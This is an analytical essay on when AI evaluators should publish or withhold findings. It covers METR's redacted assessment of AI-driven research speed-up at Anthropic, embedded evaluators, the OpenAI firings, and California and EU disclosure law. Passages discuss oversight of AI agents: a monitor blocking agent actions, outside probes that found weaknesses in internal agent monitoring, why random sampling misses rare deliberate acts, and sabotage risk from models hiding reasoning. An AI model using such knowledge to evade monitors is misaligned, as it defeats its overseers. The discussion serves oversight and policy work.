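MIRI's main worry was that nobody can predict where a basic idea will lead. Some ideas make computing safer without making it more powerful. Interval arithmetic, for example, tracks rounding errors but does not speed up any calculation. Probability theory, by contrast, can't recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI's researchers also reported that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. The institute could still release a result later or share it only with chosen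 groups.

MIRI expected the policy to reduce the feedback it received and make recruiting harder. It also acknowledged that releasing a result later would leave others less time to build on it.

These reasons apply better to basic theory than to tests. An evaluator can usually judge whether a test identifies a weakness that developers could fix this year, whereas MIRI was worried about consequences five or ten years away. MIRI later turned towards policy and outreach, as *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes, and secret findings are of little use for persuading governments.

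Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research helps people who would misuse it more than those who would defend against the misuse. In computer security, publishing a flaw often favors the defenders, because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Many misuses of AI have no such fix. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

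Their framework is about deliberate misuse, but they suggest it also applies to people who use research carelessly. In self-improvement, the careless user would be a company that speeds up its research without enough safety work, and the defenders would be governments and safety researchers. These defenders are much slower than those in computer security because new laws and better ways to monitor agents take months or years.

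The people who gain most from publication are those who can use a finding but could not have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The argument that developers already know a finding is therefore limited. A leading company probably understands its own agents better than any outsider does, but a smaller company with good engineers may not. Who gains also depends on what is published, since a new insight helps strong research teams most, while working code helps weaker teams that could not have written it.

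Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse for publishing that someone else would soon publish the same thing, arguing that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. An evaluator can still consider how soon developers would discover a finding on their own. Evaluators should also consult one another. If five of them hold the same dangerous finding and each has an independent 20% chance of misjudging it as safe, there is a 67% chance that at least one will publish it.

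### Openness between rivals

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a newer paper, examines whether companies race harder when they can see each other's progress. It models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety, both face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is high enough, it can keep both companies to a safe pace without government intervention. Restraint becomes harder if they can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a company that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

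*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, is less favorable to openness. In its model, each company prefers to stop only after seeing the other stop, and it loses less by waiting when news travels faster. Clark explains that when the companies trust each other moderately, more transparency can therefore destroy an agreement to stop early, and the agreement becomes stable again only once news travels fast enough. When trust is low, both companies race until a disaster happens.

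Both models cover what companies can observe of each other's progress, but not how they achieved it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also leaves out the possibility that a company copies something from its rival's results. The two papers therefore give some support to publishing timely capability measurements, but none to publishing methods.

### A rule for deciding what to publish

An evaluator can put the benefit and the harm into the same unit, such as months of preparation for dangerous AI:

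publish if p × G > q × m

Here p is the chance that publication changes an important decision, and G is how many months of extra preparation the better decision is worth. The chance that developers act on the information is q, and m is how many months sooner dangerous systems then arrive. If developers would have learned the same thing within two months anyway, m is at most two.

Evaluators should apply the rule to each part of a publication separately, counting only what that part adds to those already public. Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a company's new agents have doubled the pace of its research, while earlier agents hardly helped. The numbers in the table are invented.

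| Item | p | G | Benefit | q | m | Harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | 20% | 6 | 1.2 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | Publish |
| Exact score, with its margin of error | 5% | 6 | 0.3 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 | Publish |
| Task set and scoring program | 2% | 6 | 0.12 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | Withhold |
| Account of what caused the speed-up | 3% | 6 | 0.18 | 60% | 3 | 1.8 | Withhold |

The headline result gives a government most of what it needs to act. Publishing it may make rivals hurry, but the harm would outweigh the benefit only if publication brought dangerous systems forward by more than 2.4 months, nearly five times the assumed figure. The exact score lets forecasters calculate how far to move their estimates and gives developers almost nothing beyond the headline result. If publishing the exact score seemed likely to start a contest between companies, the evaluator could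 publish a range instead.

Outsiders need to see tasks to judge whether a test is fair, but a few retired examples would meet most of that need, and the evaluator could show the rest to a small group of reviewers. Publishing open-ended questions that only people can grade would also do less harm, since developers could not easily train on them.

The account of causes is the hardest item, because forecasters also need to know whether better agents or extra chips caused the speed-up. A rough account is usually enough. For example, Anthropic's redactions left in METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, which is useful to forecasters but doesn't describe any method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly treats some work on assessing dangerous capabilities as a shared interest, but says that methods for drawing out more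 dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

These decisions can change over time. In the example, the full account becomes worth publishing once m falls below 0.3, which would happen if developers were about nine days from finding the cause themselves. An evaluator who gets nearly equal figures for benefit and harm should wait and set a date to decide again, because publication can't be undone. The drawback of waiting is that a government may make its decision in the meantime.

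### The forecaster with a secret test

Beren Millidge's *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) gives reasons to doubt a forecaster who says that a particular test would change their mind about self-improvement but is too dangerous to describe. Millidge had often heard people in AI safety call an idea extremely hazardous, but when they told him the idea, he found it had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. Someone with a secret idea gains status and gets no criticism, which Millidge compares to a market where nobody can bet against an overpriced stock.

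He would accept such a claim only with strong evidence that the idea substantially advances AI, works at scale, is not already known and has no implications for safety. These conditions are too strict for a test, because a test always has implications for safety, and an idea can be important before it works at scale if other necessary pieces are missing. But his point about feedback does apply to tests, because a test that nobody else has examined may have an obvious flaw.

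The claim alone should therefore have little effect. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the secret test would be decisive. If a forecaster with a decisive test has a 60% chance of making the claim and one with a poor test has a 40% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the reader's confidence in the test rises to 39%. The reader should not change their estimate of the risk from self-improvement, since nobody has reported a result.

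The forecaster can make the claim more useful by publishing numbers without describing the test. For example, they might put the risk at 20% now, expect to raise it to 50% if an AI system passed, and see a 10% chance of a pass by the end of 2027. To be consistent, they would then have to lower their estimate to about 17% if no system passes by that date.

A sealed prediction would stop the forecaster from deciding afterwards what the test had been. The forecaster writes down the test, the passing score, the deadline and both planned estimates, then adds a long random string so that nobody can guess the text. A standard program turns the document into a short code called a cryptographic hash. Changing even a comma would produce a different code, and nobody can work out the text from the code. The forecaster publishes the code immediately and the document later, when anyone can check that the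 two match.

Sealing has weaknesses. Someone could seal ten contradictory predictions and open only the one that came true, so forecasters should number their seals and agree to count any they never open as failures. A seal also can't show that the test was good. If describing the test would still be dangerous at the deadline, the forecaster cannot open the seal.

Trusted referees could help with both problems. They would read the test in confidence and publish answers to a few questions, such as whether it has a clear passing score, whether its idea is already public, and whether a pass would surprise them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, recommends statements of this kind from third parties where full reporting could be hazardous. If referees approve 80% of decisive tests and 20% of poor ones, their approval has a likelihood ratio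 of 4 and raises a reader's confidence that a test is decisive from 30% to 63%.

METR acted as this kind of referee for Anthropic's February risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark every conclusion that relied on material Anthropic had not published, but it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. Referees of a secret test should also judge whether the secrecy is needed, since outsiders have most reason to doubt that part of the claim.

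Referees also need enough information to judge the test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes several levels of access for outside evaluators, where more access allows more accurate judgments but exposes more secrets. Millidge expects any small trusted group to be overloaded and to lack some of the necessary expertise. Many of the people best able to judge a test of AI research are employed by the companies that the forecaster wants to keep the test from. Academics and former company researchers could serve instead, and the forecaster should let a known skeptic choose at least one of the referees.

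## What has been published and what has been withheld

In the autumn of 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw a great deal of the company's internal data but could publish only part of what it learned.

### The redacted assessment

According to thezvi, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove anything that was not already public, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

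METR opens the assessment, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German, by pointing readers to a table of key evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table or an explanation in the text covers every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. METR adds that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove.

The public version includes the trend in benchmark scores, the results of staff surveys and some remarks from interviews. One researcher told METR that colleagues find promising directions because they "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", according to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, a detailed description of the data METR had seen, and most of the reasoning behind the estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed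 estimates of the acceleration itself, according to KSL. Outsiders can examine some of the evidence that progress sped up, but very little of the evidence about why or whether it will continue.

This has made the public debate lopsided. Toby Ord argues that part of the rise in scores was a one-time jump from the larger training run behind Claude Mythos, and that progress was otherwise only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the benchmark scores, which were just the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had left in. If Shlegeris is right, METR's conclusion could still hold even if a critic refuted everything in the public version.

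### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish said Anthropic is not revealing what is driving the speed-up because the information is commercially sensitive and because publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worry METR. McCandlish thinks this was the right decision but says Anthropic is still assessing the pros and cons.

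Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more, but neither strongly justifies hiding the evidence from people who don't build AI and can keep a secret, such as officials at a government safety institute. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the information. Letting a few officials read it in confidence would carry less risk of a leak than a subpoena. If a company refused even that, its concern about a roadmap would be much less convincing.

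METR says the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine the evidence, so another competent evaluator might have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the unredacted report on the same terms. That would take days rather than the eleven weeks METR spent, and it would show how much the conclusion depends on who reads the evidence.

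Another objection concerns Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", although a private figure implied 1.97. KSL reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". McCandlish's reasons do not explain the wording, since METR's preferred "roughly two" would have revealed nothing to competitors about Anthropic's methods. It would, however, have shown readers that the company was close to its own threshold.

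According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold. It based this on its current pace and what it expects from its next models, and said of the implications only that it was evaluating them. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, which may be why the filing was more direct than the risk report. The evidence had also changed by then, so the filing does not prove that the August wording was dishonest.

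### Why METR accepted the redactions in 2025

A year earlier, METR had approved of Anthropic's redactions in a similar case. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the models take on their own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compares the full text with the redacted one. Anthropic asked METR to judge four things:

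- the nature and extent of the redactions
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons for them
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether they affected any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report

The redactions were fairly small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction, so readers could be sure that the rest of the text was complete. METR agreed that the details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models, and thought that publishing them would do little for safety or transparency.

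The only redactions important to METR's own assessment concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarize this information. The final report disclosed that METR had received an estimate of the growth in effective compute, but not the estimate itself. METR considered that appropriate and found the redactions justified on balance.

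The cases differ mainly in what METR was trying to find out. In 2025 the central claims were that the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks and could not hide their reasoning well. Anyone could use these models to look for counterexamples, and evidence that a model makes mistakes does not help a competitor build a better one. In 2026 METR wanted to know what was speeding up Anthropic's research, and a detailed answer would tell other companies how to speed up theirs. Some of the evidence also came from models that were not available to the public. So the two reasons that justified removing a few details in 2025 could justify removing most of the evidence in 2026.

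In 2025 Anthropic redacted its own report and METR judged the result, whereas in 2026 Anthropic redacted METR's report. When a company redacts its assessor's report, the assessor's argument can look weaker than it is, even if each cut is reasonable by itself.

METR's review of the February 2026 risk report falls between these cases. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a confidential supplement that included results from internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. So more has been withheld as the questions have moved from how models behave to how fast research is going. Later assessments of self-improvement will probably resemble the one from November more than the one from 2025, unless companies agree to different terms.

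### How METR's terms have changed

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI reviewed the text before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later said the published version left out details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a publication not meant as formal oversight.

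METR had more independence in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the final public report.

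Companies could leave the pilot without any announcement until they had approved the use of their information. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth left after an unfavorable finding. METR also mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It did this partly to preserve its relationships with the companies, since they give access voluntarily and can withdraw it.

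In October 2026 METR published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. It set out questions about the acceleration of AI research that METR thinks the public needs answered to judge that risk. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access.

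METR used these questions in its assessment of Anthropic. It explained how the evidence had changed its answers, then presented the findings separately. Separating the two lets METR publish a conclusion when it can't publish the reasons. Stating the questions in advance also makes it harder for either side to avoid an awkward one later, though a company can still redact the evidence behind the answer.

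### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

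Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted content. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, conducts narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. A middle tier of evaluators, between SecureBio and METR, will see more than SecureBio does and be able to publish without permission.

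McCandlish describes the acceleration assessment as separate from this program, and Anthropic's right to redact was much broader there. The categories UA.News lists are customer data, privileged legal information and details of model architecture. An analysis of research bottlenecks would not obviously fit any of them. METR should be able to publish much more of the evidence in its next assessment if Anthropic keeps to those categories. If that assessment is just as heavily redacted, the new terms will have changed little.

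OpenAI has also promised to bring in embedded evaluators. CNA reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, fearing that findings would reveal trade secrets, but that Anthropic became more open during the talks. METR's *Updates* describes one test at OpenAI in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks probing the company's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. No outside group has published an assessment of OpenAI's acceleration comparable to the one of Anthropic, so outsiders depend on figures that OpenAI chose to release, such as its agents' success rates on research tasks.

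Critics doubt that a handful of people can keep up. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Anthropic's monitor blocked more than 20,000 agent actions in August. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours, while six people work about 960 hours a month.

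Evaluators could instead check 300 of the 20,000 actions at random, which would take 25 hours. If they found no serious cases, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the actions were serious. That could still leave about 200 serious actions, and a single one might matter. Random checks work well for finding common problems but poorly for finding the rare, deliberate ones that worry people most about self-improving systems.

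The evaluators' independence is also in question because the companies choose them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, which removes the most direct conflict of interest, but it still needs the companies' cooperation.

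Each additional evaluator also adds a way for secrets to leak. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they discuss it by code name. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to limit what evaluators take away, but not what they may look at on the premises.

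### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators get much of their information from employees, so what employees are allowed to tell them matters. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

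The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still pass on something that company policy protects. An outsider would need to see the messages, the policy and any instructions the researchers had received to judge whether that happened. Whoever is right, employees who aren't sure what they may say to an evaluator will probably say less. A company could reduce this problem by giving staff a written list of what they may discuss and promising not to punish honest mistakes. Private interviews,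 which METR asked for five days later, would help only if staff also had that protection.

### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, including an agreement on independent evaluations that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed at the White House. California and the European Union have set some minimum requirements.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), applies its strictest rules to companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risks from using their models internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state's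 Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law exempts the summaries sent to the office from public records requests.

A company may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Both of McCandlish's reasons would fit these grounds, one as a trade secret and the other as public safety. The company must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

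The law protects employees responsible for managing safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. That list does not include outside evaluators, so the law would not clearly protect a researcher who told METR about such a danger.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most advanced models, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries may leave out anything that would weaken the companies' safeguards or reveal sensitive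 commercial information.

Neither text requires a company to publish how fast its research is going. The European model report is due when a company puts a model on the market, which could be months after the model began speeding up research internally. California's summaries of internal risk partly fill this gap, but they go only to officials and may contain much less than METR saw.

### Who can check what

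An evaluator can also hide its test from the company. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AILuminate, a test that the industry group MLCommons administers privately, with reserve questions to replace old ones. Staff at Google DeepMind wrote of one such arrangement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Such a test reveals nothing about how the company does its research.

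| Arrangement | What the public can check | Who can check more | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication, as with a public benchmark | The tasks, the scoring and, for available models, the results | Nobody needs special access | Developers train on the tasks or use them to guide research |
| Summary with redactions, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic | The remaining evidence, and whether conclusions depend on what is missing | METR can check the data it received, and Anthropic can check all of it | Another evaluator might interpret the hidden evidence differently |
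| Private test set, as with AILuminate | The scores and any sample questions | The evaluator can check every question and answer | The questions may be unfair or contain errors that nobody else can find |
| Outside reviewer with full access, which METR's staff at Anthropic nearly have | The reviewer's conclusions and its objections to redactions | The reviewer can check internal records and question staff | The reviewer may miss something, or depend too much on the company |
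| Report to government only, as with California's summaries of internal risk | Almost nothing | Officials can check the summary, but not necessarily the data behind it | Officials may lack the expertise or the legal power to question it |

A private test set would help show whether Anthropic's models really improved twice as fast, because an evaluator could run the same hidden tasks on old and new models, but explaining the cause requires access to research records. AVERI, an auditing organization led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits and argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. MINT Research says such access is becoming a legal obligation, and AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill that became SB 315.

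The best combination for reporting the causes of an acceleration would be two independent reviewers with full access, a public summary, and an unredacted copy for a government body with the expertise to question it. The reviewers would write down their estimates of AI's share of the acceleration before comparing them, then publish both. If one estimated 80% and the other 40%, readers would learn how uncertain the figure is without learning anything about Anthropic's methods.
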